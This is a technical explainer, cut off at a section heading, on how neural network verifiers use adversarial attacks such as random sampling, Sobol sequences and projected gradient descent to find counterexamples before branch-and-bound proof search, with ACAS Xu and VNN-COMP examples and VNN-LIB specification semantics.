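# Running adversarial attacks before proof search in neural network verifiers

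## What a verifier must decide, and why it may attack first

A neural network verifier is a program for establishing, with mathematical certainty, whether a trained network behaves as required on every input in a given set. It can finish with either a proof that the requirement holds or a counterexample, which is an input that breaks it. Many verifiers look for a counterexample first by briefly running adversarial attacks, which are fast searches for inputs that make a network go wrong. They begin the computationally intensive search for a proof only if the attacks find nothing.

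The practice developed around image classifiers, where tiny, sometimes invisible changes to a picture can alter the predicted class. It now extends to controllers, power systems and text filters. Much of the vocabulary comes from the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), which has compared verifiers every year since 2020.

### Two instances

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) defines an instance, a single verification question, as a network, a specification and a time limit. The specification gives a region of allowed inputs and a condition on the outputs.

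One benchmark in the 2026 competition uses networks that sort small photographs into 100 classes. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values apiece, so the network takes 3,072 numbers and returns 100 scores, and the highest score decides the class. Take a picture *x* that the network classifies correctly as class *t*. The allowed region contains every picture *x′* in which no colour value differs from the original by more than a small amount ε:

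‖*x′* − *x*‖∞ ≤ ε

A typical ε is 1/255, one step on the usual 256-level brightness scale. The property is that class *t* keeps the highest score everywhere in this region. A counterexample is a picture in the region for which some other class scores at least as high. The verifier has 100 seconds to decide whether the property holds.

The other standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) used 45 prototype networks for this system as their test case. The networks were a proposed replacement for a lookup table of more than two gigabytes. Each has five inputs: the distance to the intruding aircraft, two angles and the two aircraft's speeds. Each also has five outputs, which score the possible advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system chooses the advisory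 with the *lowest* score.

Property 3 of the ten that Katz and colleagues wrote down covers an intruder aircraft that is directly ahead and approaching. The intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away and within 0.06 radians of straight ahead, its heading is nearly opposite, and both aircraft are flying faster than 950 feet per second. Under these conditions, "clear of conflict" must never have the lowest score. A search for a counterexample can vary only five numbers here, compared with 3,072 for the photograph.

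### Holds, violated, unknown

A verifier gives one of three answers. "Holds" means that no counterexample exists in the region, and "violated" means that one does. "Unknown" means that the tool could not settle the question, usually because it ran out of time or its method was too imprecise.

All three outcomes occur in MathWorks' MATLAB example *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks*. Property 3 holds on 42 of the 45 networks and fails on the other three. Property 2, which forbids "clear of conflict" from being the worst-scored option when the intruder is distant and slow, fails on 39 networks and holds on four. On the remaining two, the procedure reached its limit without an answer. VNN-COMP awards 10 points for a correct "holds" or "violated" and none for an "unknown", but deducts 150 for an incorrect answer.

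Competition files use other words for the same answers, and the words run opposite to what a newcomer expects. Brix, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)*, state the property as a claim about every input. If φ is the allowed region, ψ the set of acceptable outputs and *N* the network, the claim is

for all *x*: if *x* is in φ, then *N*(*x*) is in ψ.

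The verifier receives the negation of that claim:

there is an *x* such that *x* is in φ and *N*(*x*) is not in ψ.

VNN-LIB, the standard file format for specifications, follows the second form. A VNN-LIB file describes a counterexample. For property 3, with Y0 standing for the "clear of conflict" score, the output half of the file amounts to this:

```
(assert (<= Y0 Y1))
(assert (<= Y0 Y2))
(assert (<= Y0 Y3))
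(assert (<= Y0 Y4))
```

These lines describe the bad event, in which "clear of conflict" scores no higher than any alternative. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) defines a query as satisfiable if some input makes all the assertions true together. So "sat" means the property is violated and "unsat" means it holds. The image example needs an "or" over the 99 wrong classes, since misclassification into any one of them violates the property.

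The format has no way to state the desired property directly. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that whoever writes the file must negate the property by hand. It is easy to make mistakes here, and even VeriVITAL's *ACAS Xu Collision Avoidance*, a tutorial for the verifier NNV, describes the output inequalities in such a file as the safety property, although the competition reads them as its negation.

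### Why proofs are expensive

The margin *m*(*x*) expresses the output condition as a single number, which is positive when the property is satisfied at *x* and negative when it is violated there. For the image classifier, the margin can be the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the other classes. The property holds if the smallest margin in the region is above zero. A verifier cannot evaluate the network at every point, so it computes a guaranteed lower bound on that smallest margin.

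Bound propagation quickly computes a range that is certain to contain each neuron's value. It starts from the ranges of the inputs and works through the network layer by layer. The nonlinear steps are the difficult part. In most networks that verifiers handle, these are ReLUs, which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero.

Simple interval arithmetic can fail to prove a true property. Suppose the input *x* ranges from −1 to 1, two neurons compute ReLU(*x*) and ReLU(−*x*), and the output is their sum. The property to prove is that the output stays below 1.5. It is true, because the output equals the absolute value of *x* and never exceeds 1. But each neuron ranges from 0 to 1, so interval arithmetic only bounds the sum between 0 and 2. This bound is too loose to prove the property because the intervals don't reflect that the two neurons are never both positive.

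One remedy is to split the input range at 0. If *x* is at least 0, the second neuron is 0 and the output lies between 0 and 1. If *x* is negative, the same holds with the neurons exchanged. The output is below 1.5 in both halves, which completes the proof. This method, called branch-and-bound, divides an unsettled problem into smaller ones, bounds each, and keeps dividing those that remain unsettled. Another remedy is to compute a tighter bound. According to a blog post by ETH SRI, a research lab at ETH Zurich, the verifier MN-BaB carries linear functions of the input through the network instead of intervals. In the toy case, ReLU(*x*) is at most (*x* + 1)/2 and ReLU(−*x*) is at most (1 − *x*)/2. Adding these cancels the *x* and gives a bound of exactly 1.

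Real networks are rarely this easy to verify, and strong verifiers combine splitting with tighter bounds. Only a ReLU whose input range contains zero needs splitting, but each split turns one problem into two, so *n* such neurons can produce up to 2ⁿ subproblems. Tighter bounds reduce that number by settling branches earlier, but they do not remove the worst case. Katz and colleagues proved that the verification problem for ReLU networks is NP-complete, and no known algorithm for NP-complete problems avoids exponential growth on every input.

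Katz and colleagues took 394,517 seconds to prove property 1, an upper limit on the "clear of conflict" score, for 41 ACAS Xu networks with only 300 ReLUs each. That is an average of about two hours and forty minutes per network, and the proofs needed more than 1.5 million splits in total. Four further networks timed out. Tools have improved enormously since 2017, and the 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds for each ACAS Xu instance, but networks have also grown. Ladner and colleagues describe a run of α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the 2026 competition, on 60,000 robustness questions about six image classifiers. With 1,000 seconds allowed for each question, 2,994 remained unresolved.

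### What one input can settle

A counterexample can be checked without any of this machinery, by confirming that it lies in the region, running it through the network once and reading off the output. Katz and colleagues use this check to show that the problem belongs to NP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have short, quickly checkable evidence. No comparably short evidence is known in general for the answer "holds".

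In terms of the margin, the situation fits on one line. For any lower bound *L* that a proof method guarantees, and any input *x′* in the region that an attack has tried,

*L* ≤ smallest margin in the region ≤ *m*(*x′*).

Let *L* be a proven lower bound on the margin *m* over all allowed inputs, and let *x′* be one of those inputs. If *L* is above zero, the property holds. If *m*(*x′*) is below zero, the property is violated, however crude the search that found *x′*. If *L* is negative and *m*(*x′*) is positive, the instance is still undecided. An attack searches for an *x′* with a lower margin, so it can find a violation but cannot raise *L* to prove the property.

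Therefore, no number of failed attacks can prove that a region contains no violating inputs. If violating inputs make up one millionth of the region, a hundred independent random samples will miss all of them with probability 0.999999¹⁰⁰, or about 99.99%. A gradient attack searches more effectively than random sampling, but it also checks only finitely many points. The developers of an earlier version of the aircraft system tested it in 1.5 million simulated encounters, and Katz and colleagues judged even that insufficient to show that the networks contain no faulty behaviour.

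A verification method is sound if its answers are correct, and complete if it would eventually settle every instance it supports, given unlimited time and exact arithmetic. An attack that properly checks its counterexamples is sound when it returns "violated", but it is incomplete because it can never return "holds". Bound propagation on its own can establish "holds", but a loose bound leaves open whether a counterexample exists. Branch-and-bound can be complete for ReLU networks because once every ReLU is fixed as on or off, the remaining problem is linear and can be solved exactly.

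Roy and colleagues note that many verifiers reason about a network as a function on the real numbers, while the deployed network runs in floating-point arithmetic with rounding errors. Even a sound verifier's proof therefore does not strictly carry over to the deployed network.

Proof search can also find counterexamples, so a verifier has no logical need for a separate attack. Reluplex, the verifier that Katz and colleagues built, found them by adjusting and splitting ReLUs. *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)* (2020) reports that Reluplex needed only 2.15 and 4.32 seconds on two networks that violate property 3. The proofs for the 42 networks on which the property holds had averaged about 670 seconds in the original experiments, on different hardware. But on property 8, which requires one of two mild advisories when vertical separation is large, Reluplex took 40,102 seconds, over eleven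 hours, to find a counterexample. A few seconds of attack could avoid a delay of that size, but they are wasted whenever the property holds, since the proof must then start from the beginning with less time left.

Adversarial attacks are more commonly used to estimate how robust a classifier is, and a verifier uses their results differently. Suppose an attack breaks 300 of 1,000 correctly classified test pictures. A researcher estimating robustness may report that the classifier withstood the attack on 70% of them. That figure is an upper limit on the share that is robust, because a better attack might break more. A verifier counts the 300 broken instances as finished, provided the counterexamples pass their checks. It passes the other 700 to the proof stage, because a failed attack doesn't establish whether an instance is robust.

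### The basic procedure

According to VeriVITAL's *ONNX & VNNLIB Support*, NNV's competition script follows a simple version of this plan, trying 100 random samples and, if none is a counterexample, computing a set that contains every possible output. More elaborate verifiers add gradient attacks and repeated splitting. The general order is as follows.

1. **Read the specification.** Load the network, the allowed input region, the output condition that counts as a violation and the time limit.
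2. **Attack.** For a limited time, try random inputs or run projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly nudges an input towards a violation and returns it to the allowed region after each step. If no candidate appears, go to step 4.
3. **Check the candidate.** Confirm that it lies inside the region, run it through the original network and test the output against the violation condition. If it passes, answer "violated" and stop. If it fails, discard it and continue.
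4. **Bound.** Compute a guaranteed lower bound on the margin over the whole region. If the bound is above zero, answer "holds" and stop.
5. **Split.** Divide the open problem, by input range or by the state of a ReLU, and bound each part. Drop every part whose lower bound is above zero and split the others again. Send any possible counterexample that appears along the way to step 3.
6. **Answer.** Report "holds" if no open part remains, "violated" if a counterexample has passed its check, and "unknown" if the time limit arrives first or the tool has no further way to split.

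## Turning a specification into an objective an attack can minimise

A specification file lists assertions, each true or false at a given input. These truth values are enough to recognise a counterexample, but they don't show which way to move the input to find one. A gradient attack therefore needs a number that falls as the input approaches a violation, such as the margin, which a tool can build automatically from the file.

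### From assertions to a margin

Each assertion compares two quantities. For *a* ≤ *b*, the gap *g* = *a* − *b* is zero or negative when the assertion is true, and otherwise measures how far the assertion is from being true.

If a violation requires several assertions together, they are all true exactly when the largest gap is at most zero. If any one of them is enough, the smallest gap decides. Competition specifications combine the two cases. As Müller, Brix and colleagues (2022) explain in *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)*, they are disjunctions over conjunctions: an "or" over groups of conditions, with an "and" inside each group. The margin is therefore

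*m*(*x*) = min over groups *k* of [ max over conditions *i* in group *k* of *g*ₖᵢ(*x*) ].

A negative value is a violation, as before, and at exactly zero the answer depends on whether the file uses ≤ or <.

For an image of class *t*, each wrong class *j* has its own group, containing a single condition with the gap *y*ₜ − *y*ⱼ. The smallest of these gaps is the classifier's margin described earlier, the true-class score minus the highest other score. Property 3 of ACAS Xu instead has one group of four conditions, so its margin is the largest of the four gaps, which equals Y0 minus the lowest other score.

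Take a network with three output scores. Input A produces (*y*₀, *y*₁, *y*₂) = (2.0, 1.5, 0.4) and input B produces (1.2, 1.5, 0.4).

| Violation condition | Margin | At A | At B |
|---|---|---|---|
| *y*₁ ≥ *y*₀ or *y*₂ ≥ *y*₀ | min(*y*₀ − *y*₁, *y*₀ − *y*₂) | 0.5 | −0.3 |
| *y*₁ ≥ *y*₀ and *y*₂ ≥ *y*₀ | max(*y*₀ − *y*₁, *y*₀ − *y*₂) | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| (*y*₁ ≥ *y*₀ and *y*₂ ≥ *y*₀) or *y*₂ ≥ 1 | min(max(*y*₀ − *y*₁, *y*₀ − *y*₂), 1 − *y*₂) | 0.6 | 0.6 |

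Input B is a counterexample to the first specification only.

The min and max can nest to any depth, which sometimes saves a lot of work. Ladner and colleagues describe an object-detection benchmark whose property holds as long as at least one predicted bounding box still identifies the object with enough confidence, so a violation requires every box to fail. If there were ten boxes and each could fail in two ways, an "or" of "and" groups would need 2¹⁰ = 1,024 groups, while the nested formula would need 20 gaps.

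### One joint attack or many targeted ones

The min and max give the margin the right sign, but at almost every input the gradient comes only from the gap that decides the margin's value. With 100 classes, each step of an attack on the joint margin pushes towards the wrong class with the highest score and ignores the other 98.

That class can be a dead end. Suppose the input is one number *x* between −1 and 1, and two wrong classes have the gaps

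*y*ₜ − *y*₁ = 0.4 − 0.3*x* and *y*ₜ − *y*₂ = 0.6 + 0.8*x*.

The network never predicts class 1, since that class's gap is still 0.1 at *x* = 1. It predicts class 2 whenever *x* is below −0.75. Class 1 has the smaller gap at *x* = 0, so a joint attack starting there moves right and gets stuck at *x* = 1. An attack aimed at class 2 moves left from the same point and finds a counterexample. The joint attack would find one from any start below about −0.18, where the two gaps are equal. That covers 41% of uniformly random starts, so a few restarts would probably be enough here. In thousands of dimensions, the region of successful starts may be far smaller.

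A targeted attack minimises *y*ₜ − *y*ⱼ for one fixed class *j*, so its direction doesn't switch between classes. With 100 classes, this takes 99 runs instead of one. A GPU can process many of them as a batch, but if the total number of gradient steps is fixed, each target gets about 1% of them, which may be too few for a difficult target. An attack that tries only the twenty most promising classes will miss violations that require some other class. A tool should test each candidate against the whole violation condition, since a run aimed at class 7 may cross into class 12.

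In a general specification, a target corresponds to one disjunct, and the input must meet every condition in it. When the objective is the maximum gap, each step acts only on the largest gap and may widen another, so the search can alternate between two conditions. Summing the positive gaps instead lets every unmet condition contribute to the gradient.

### Several boxes, linked inputs and VNN-LIB 2.0

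The allowed region may be a disjunction of several boxes. PGD returns to a single box by clipping each coordinate to its range, but a run that starts in one box will rarely reach a distant one. The simple solution is to do a separate set of runs for each box. If the boxes have different output conditions, the tool must also keep each box paired with its own condition, because an output forbidden for box 2 may be harmless for an input from box 1.

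Some properties compare the output with the input. The LinearizeNN benchmark, which Ladner and colleagues include in the 2026 competition, asks whether an aircraft-taxiing controller stays close to a linear approximation of itself:

*a*·*x* + *b* + *l* ≤ *y* ≤ *a*·*x* + *b* + *u*.

The margin is the distance to the nearer limit, min(*y* − (*a*·*x* + *b* + *l*), (*a*·*x* + *b* + *u*) − *y*). Changing *x* moves both the output and the limits, so the gradient has to include both effects. Because of limitations in VNN-LIB, the benchmark's designers added a skip connection that copies the inputs to the output side of the network and a linear layer that combines them there. An ordinary attack then computes the right gradient.

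VNN-LIB 2.0 makes some of this network surgery unnecessary. Roy and colleagues keep the connectives, comparisons and arithmetic of version 1.0 but give them a formal grammar. A query can now declare several networks, each with several inputs and outputs, and can refer to values in hidden layers. A condition on a hidden value adds another gap, which the attack can compute in the same forward pass.

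Queries that involve multiple networks change the search more. To look for a failure of monotonicity, a query can declare a network *f* and a second copy marked `equal-to`, with inputs *A* and *C*, and assert that *A* ≤ *C* while *f*(*A*) > *f*(*C*). For ACAS Xu, the attack then varies ten numbers instead of five. Clipping each input separately does not guarantee *A* ≤ *C*, so an attack can add the gap *A* − *C* to its objective, or search over *A* and a non-negative difference *C* − *A*. The related marker `isomorphic-to` covers networks with the same structure but different weights, such as a network before and after retraining. The 2026 competition had 50 monotonicity instances and 50 isomorphic-network instances for ACAS Xu, all available only in the new format.

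Equality is awkward in either version. The condition *a* = *b* amounts to two inequalities, and the larger of their gaps is |*a* − *b*|. This is never negative, so the search has to make *a* and *b* exactly equal instead of crossing a boundary.

### DNNF: changing the network to suit the attack

Most published attacks only test whether a classifier's prediction can change. *Reducing DNN Properties to Enable Falsification with Adversarial Attacks* (Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer, 2021) presents DNNF (deep neural network falsifier), a tool that converts other properties into questions of this form. The paper illustrates it with DroNet, a network that reads a 200 × 200 greyscale image and gives a drone a steering angle *S* and a collision probability *P*. The property requires *S* to stay between −5 and 5 degrees whenever *P* is at most 0.1.

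1. Negate the property and split it into disjuncts. DroNet has two: *P* ≤ 0.1 with *S* < −5, and *P* ≤ 0.1 with *S* > 5. Each becomes a separate problem.
2. Rewrite every condition with ≤. The strict condition *S* < −5 becomes *S* ≤ *c*, where *c* is the largest representable number below −5. Such a number exists in floating-point arithmetic but not among the real numbers. The conditions now have the form *Az* ≤ *b*, where *z* contains the network's outputs and inputs.
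3. Put a linear layer in front of the network. It multiplies each coordinate by the width of its allowed range and adds the lower limit, so the attack always searches a cube with sides from 0 to 1. DroNet's pixels already have this range.
4. Carry the original inputs forward and place them beside the outputs, in case a condition mentions both.
5. Add a layer with one neuron per condition, computing ReLU(*Az* − *b*). Each neuron is zero if the input meets its condition and otherwise equals the gap. One final output adds these neurons up, and a second is always zero.
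6. Attack the result as a two-class classifier. The first class means "no violation" and wins while the sum is positive. A tie at zero is a violation, and passing the attack's input through the layer from step 3 gives the counterexample.

Suppose DroNet returns *P* = 0.3 and *S* = −4. For the disjunct with *S* < −5, the gaps are 0.2 and about 1, so the sum is about 1.2. The angle's gap dominates the sum only because the angle is in degrees. Multiplying a condition by a positive constant changes the gradient but not which inputs are counterexamples, so a tool can rescale the conditions to comparable sizes before it starts.

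Shriver and colleagues prove that the original property holds exactly when all the rewritten ones do. The proof allows any input region made of convex, flat-sided shapes, but their implementation handled only boxes. It still fully supported 13 of the 17 benchmarks they examined, while the algorithm itself can fully support 16.

With an hour per problem, the five attacks and one fuzzing tool together found violations of 82 out of 100 properties of self-driving networks. Four verifiers found 33, all of which the attacks also found. PGD found violations of all ten DroNet properties, while none of the verifiers could handle that network's structure. The verifiers are now old, so these results are poor evidence about current ones, but they show that attacks can work well on properties other than robustness once the properties are in a form the attacks can use.

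According to *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (2021), DNNF entered that year with its own version of PGD and could handle direct comparisons between an output and an input. *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) still uses DNNF to apply standard attacks to limits on a network's output values. *Property Reduction*, a page in the documentation of DNNF's companion tool DNNV, describes a variant that drops the two-class formulation and checks whether the sum itself always stays above zero.

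Creating one problem per disjunct produces 99 problems for robustness over 100 classes. Ladner and colleagues report that Agate, a new verifier Shriver entered in the 2026 competition, combines all the subproblems into a single model. One way to do this is to output the smallest of the sums. That requires only one attack, but as with the joint objective, the attack tends to pursue the nearest disjunct. Agate finished last, partly because a bug outside this transformation corrupted its counterexamples.

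### CGDTest: a loss built from logic

Nagisetty, Graves and colleagues (2023), in *CGDTest*, leave the network alone and translate the logic into a loss. CGDTest was the only incomplete tool in the 2022 competition. Its main rules are short:

- *a* ≤ *b* becomes max(*a* − *b*, 0).
- "And" becomes a sum of losses.
- "Or" becomes a product of losses.
- "Not" moves inwards until it reverses a comparison.

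The constraint loss is zero when the input meets the whole constraint and positive otherwise. CGDTest starts from a random input and computes this loss and an ordinary classification loss for a chosen label. It adds the two gradients, takes a step and repeats until the network predicts the label and the constraint loss is zero, or time runs out. The constraint loss can also include limits on the input, which helps when the allowed region has a complicated shape and PGD would have difficulty moving the input back into it.

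For input A in the three-score example, the methods give these values:

| Violation condition | Margin | DNNF | CGDTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| *y*₁ ≥ *y*₀ and *y*₂ ≥ *y*₀ | 1.6 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| *y*₁ ≥ *y*₀ or *y*₂ ≥ *y*₀ | 0.5 | 0.5 and 1.6, as separate problems | 0.8 |

Unlike the margin, neither loss goes below zero, so moving past the boundary doesn't reduce the loss further. Rounding is more likely to invalidate a counterexample right on the boundary than one further past it.

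The product's advantage over the minimum is that every disjunct affects its gradient. In the one-number example, the loss is (0.4 − 0.3*x*)(0.6 + 0.8*x*) until a violation appears. Its slope at *x* = 0 is 0.14, so descent moves left, towards the class that can win. About 65% of random starts now lead to the counterexample, up from 41%.

Long products scale badly, however. Ninety-nine gaps of 0.1 multiply to 10⁻⁹⁹, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero, the value that is supposed to indicate success. Ninety-nine gaps of 10 overflow. CGDTest avoids this for misclassification by using the condition "the labels differ", which adds a fixed penalty while the labels match and nothing once they differ. Nagisetty and colleagues set the penalty to 0.5. Because a constant has no slope, this term cannot guide the search, so the separate classification loss must guide it.

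### When the objective gives no direction: SAT ReLU

The SAT ReLU benchmark shows that a correct objective can be nearly useless for gradient search. Each instance encodes a logical formula made of clauses such as "*p* or *q* or not *r*". A counterexample assigns true or false to each variable so that every clause is true.

*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) gives the construction. Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1, with 0 for false and 1 for true. A clause has the penalty ReLU(1 − *s*), where *s* adds *p* for each plain variable and 1 − *r* for each negated one. The two outputs are

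*y*₁ = 1 − (sum of clause penalties),

*y*₂ = sum over all inputs of (*x* − ReLU(2*x* − 1)).

Each term of *y*₂ is zero at 0 and 1 and peaks at 0.5 halfway between them. The violation condition in the competition is *y*₁ ≥ 1 and *y*₂ ≤ 0, so requiring *y*₂ ≤ 0 rejects every non-binary input. Without that requirement, an input of all halves would satisfy any set of three-variable clauses. According to the paper, a similar condition in the complexity proof by Katz and colleagues is true for every input from 0 to 1, so it excludes nothing.

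Since *y*₁ never exceeds 1 and *y*₂ is never negative, both conditions can hold only with equality. The margin, max(1 − *y*₁, *y*₂), is zero at the satisfying assignments and positive everywhere else. The only counterexamples are therefore isolated corners of a cube.

For the single clause "*p* or *q* or *r*", a search that starts at (0, 0, 0) gets stuck, although setting *p* alone to 1 would solve the problem. The clause penalty starts at 1 and *y*₂ at 0, so the gradient of the margin raises all three inputs equally. When each reaches 1/6, both parts of the margin equal 0.5. The search stops there because raising the inputs further increases *y*₂ and lowering them increases the clause penalty. Adding the two parts, as DNNF and CGDTest would, does not help. As the inputs rise from zero, the penalty falls at the same rate as *y*₂ grows, so the sum stays at 1 and its gradient is zero from the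 start.

Starting points near the centre of the cube have a different problem. All the three-variable clauses have zero penalty there and contribute no gradient. Only *y*₂ contributes a gradient, and it pushes each input towards the nearer of 0 and 1, so the search rounds its starting point without regard to the formula. According to Ladner and colleagues, the instances have up to 100 variables and up to five clauses per variable. If the resulting assignment is effectively random, each clause is true with probability 7/8. The probability that 400 independent clauses are all true is then about 6 × 10⁻²⁴, so the search, though still sound, will almost certainly find nothing.

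Changing the search space helps more than reweighting the two outputs. SobolBox, a tool in the 2026 competition that only samples and optimises, has a mode for binary problems that rounds its samples to 0 or 1. Every candidate then has *y*₂ = 0, which leaves only the number of false clauses to reduce.

This encoding also suits the ReLU splitting that verifiers do in the proof stage. If ReLU(2*x* − 1) is off, the condition on *y*₂ forces *x* to be 0, and if it is on, *x* must be 1. Each split therefore assigns a truth value to one variable. In preliminary results on the *NeuroCodeBench* page, Edoardo Manino, who proposed the benchmark, reports that the verifier Marabou solved all the satisfiable instances instantly but began to time out on the unsatisfiable ones once they had more than two variables.

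## Searching for a counterexample by sampling and gradient steps

To lower the margin, a tool can start with the tests that need the least computation. Testing one input takes a forward pass, meaning a single run of the network. A gradient step also needs a backward pass, which typically takes about as much computation as two forward passes, so it makes sense to try a few fixed points first, then random or evenly spread ones, and then gradient steps.

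A small example shows what each method does. The input is a pair (*x*₁, *x*₂) in the unit square, and the margin is

*m*(*x*) = 1 − 2·ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1).

The ReLU is off below the diagonal *x*₁ + *x*₂ = 1, so the margin is 1 everywhere there. The margin falls above the diagonal and becomes negative once *x*₁ + *x*₂ exceeds 1.5. The violating inputs form a right triangle in the top-right corner with two sides of length 0.5, and cover 1/8 of the square.

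### The centre and the corners

In a robustness instance, the centre of the region is usually the original image. The network classifies that image correctly, so it cannot be a counterexample, though it may be a useful place to start a gradient attack. In an ACAS Xu instance, the centre could be a counterexample like any other point in the region, so it is worth checking with one forward pass.

At a corner, every input is at its lower or upper limit. Corners are good candidates because a linear function on a box takes its lowest value at one of them, and a network is often close to linear over a small region. In the example, the corner (1, 1) has margin −1, the lowest in the square.

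Five inputs give 32 corners, which a tool can test in one batch. With 3,072 inputs, the number of corners has 925 digits. All counterexamples in the SAT ReLU benchmark are corners, but testing every corner takes 1,024 runs with ten variables and is infeasible with a hundred. Testing only corners also misses violations in the interior. If the margin is |*x* − 0.33| − 0.05 for *x* between 0 and 1, the margin is positive at both ends, and only inputs between 0.28 and 0.38 are counterexamples.

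### Random samples and the violating share

Uniform sampling draws each input independently and evenly from its range. If a share *p* of the region violates the property, one sample misses with probability 1 − *p*, and *N* independent samples all miss with probability (1 − *p*)ᴺ. A 95% chance of finding a counterexample takes about 3/*p* samples when *p* is small, and 23 samples for the triangle.

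Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) call *p* the violation rate in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) lists exact rates for property 2 on three ACAS Xu networks. The other two columns follow from the formula.

| Network | Violating share | Chance with 100 samples | Samples for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
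| 4,3 | 1.43% | 76% | 208 |
| 4,9 | 0.15% | 14% | 1,996 |
| 5,8 | 2.20% | 89% | 135 |

Two thousand runs of such a small network take a fraction of a second. Computing the exact shares took about 4.5 to 12 hours per network, so a tool cannot calculate in advance how many samples it needs. On five further networks, Marzari and colleagues stopped the exact count after 24 hours and instead computed intervals with at least 99% confidence. The lowest interval starts at 0.45%, and at that rate 665 samples would be enough.

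Property 2 is a favourable case, because it covers a large region and most of the networks violate it. Violations can be rare even when a network has few inputs. In *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) sampled inputs to a six-input network that predicts whether two cars will collide. The network violated 172 of 500 properties. Sampling ten billion random points per property, which took about three minutes each, missed eight of the 172. That many points would have a 95% chance of finding a violation even if only about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the region violated the property.

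With thousands of inputs, even a severe violation can be that rare or far rarer. Suppose the margin is linear over a box with *n* inputs and equals *n*/2 at the centre. Moving any one input from the centre to its limit raises the margin by one unit in one direction and lowers it by one unit in the other. At the worst corner, all *n* inputs lower the margin, so it is −*n*/2 and the property clearly fails.

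A random point moves some inputs the right way and others the wrong way, so most of the effect cancels out. With five inputs, 2.5% of random points still have a negative margin, so 117 samples give a 95% chance of finding one. With 3,072 inputs, a violation requires the margin to fall by 1,536, but the standard deviation of the random change is only 32. By Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the probability that a sum of independent random terms strays far from its average, the share of violating points is below 10⁻¹⁶⁶, so sampling has practically no chance of finding one. The sign of the gradient shows which way to move each input, which gives the worst corner immediately.

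The violating share also depends on the allowed perturbation, ε. Webb and colleagues found that the share falls smoothly as ε shrinks on two standard collections of small images, the handwritten digits of MNIST and the objects of CIFAR-10. Each sample takes more computation on a larger network, but the number of samples needed depends only on the violating share. This holds even for the two-input benchmark TLLVerifyBench, whose networks have up to 67 million parameters according to Ladner and colleagues.

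### Evenly spread samples

Independent random points leave gaps and clusters. Low-discrepancy sequences avoid both by placing each new point in a part of the region that earlier points have left empty. The most common is the Sobol sequence. In the unit square, its first eight points are

(0, 0), (0.5, 0.5), (0.75, 0.25), (0.25, 0.75), (0.375, 0.375), (0.875, 0.875), (0.625, 0.125), (0.125, 0.625).

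Along either axis, each interval of length 1/8 contains exactly one of the eight points. The sixth point's coordinates sum to 1.75, so it is a counterexample. Eight independent random points would all miss the triangle with probability (7/8)⁸, or about 34%.

Latin hypercube sampling has a similar aim. To draw *N* points, it divides each input's range into *N* equal slices and puts one point in each slice. This guarantees even coverage of each input separately, but not of combinations of inputs.

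Evenly spaced points help when there are only a few inputs, because they can cover the region fairly densely. With 3,072 inputs, a million points are too few to cover even the combinations of upper and lower halves for 20 of the inputs, which number 1,048,576. A deterministic sequence also gives the same points every time, so rerunning it adds nothing unless the tool shifts or scrambles them.

### Projected gradient descent

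PGD uses the slope of the margin to decide where to look next. With *R* restarts, *T* steps and a step size α, it works like this:

```
choose R random starting points in the box
repeat T times:
    run the network on all R points and compute their margins
    if any margin is negative, send that point to the check and stop
    compute the gradient g of the margin at each point
    move each point:       x ← x − α · sign(g)
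    return it to the box:  x ← min(max(x, lower), upper)
test the final points in the same way
```

The sign function replaces each component of the gradient with −1, 0 or +1, so every input with a nonzero slope moves by the full α. If the margin is linear and no input may move by more than α, no other step lowers it more. But the step ignores how strongly each input affects the margin, so a gradient of (−2, −0.001) moves both inputs equally far.

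The ranges may also have different units. In property 3 of ACAS Xu, the distance varies over 300 feet and the angle to the intruder over 0.12 radians. A tool can multiply α by the width of each input's range, or first rescale the region to a cube, as DNNF does.

The last line of the loop does the projection by clipping each coordinate to its range. This takes almost no compute and keeps every tested point inside the region, apart from rounding error.

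A GPU can process all *R* points as one batch. The tool adds up their margins and computes the gradient of the sum, which gives each point its own gradient because no point affects another's margin. On a small network, thirty restarts may take little longer than one. On larger networks, memory limits the batch size. Webb and colleagues could fit only 300 inputs at a time in their sampling experiments on an image classifier with about two million parameters.

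PGD should test every point it visits, because a later step can leave the violating region. A verifier can stop the whole batch at the first counterexample.

### The example by hand

If PGD starts at (0.7, 0.6) with a step size of 0.2, the inputs sum to 1.3 and the margin is 1 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.4. The ReLU is on and the gradient is (−2, −2). Subtracting 0.2 times its sign adds 0.2 to each input, which gives (0.9, 0.8). This point is inside the square, so the projection doesn't change it. The sum is now 1.7 and the margin is 1 − 2 × 0.7 = −0.4, so PGD has found a counterexample in one step.

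If PGD starts at (0.3, 0.4), the sum is 0.7, so the ReLU is off and the gradient is (0, 0). The point never moves. The same happens from every start below the diagonal, so half of all random starts fail. The centre (0.5, 0.5) lies on the diagonal, where the ReLU has no unique slope. Common software uses zero there, so PGD gets stuck at the centre as well.

Every starting point above the diagonal leads to a violation. About 36% of all starting points reach one within one step, counting those that already violate the property. The share rises to 49% within two steps and 50% within three, and a fourth step does not increase it.

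PGD succeeds from 1/2 of its starts and random sampling from only 1/8, but a PGD run of three steps and a final test can take as much computation as ten forward passes. With ten random samples, the probability that at least one lands in the triangle is 1 − (7/8)¹⁰, or 74%. Sampling is therefore more efficient when violations are this common, which is a good reason to try it first. In the linear example with 3,072 inputs, PGD is far more efficient.

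### Step size and number of steps

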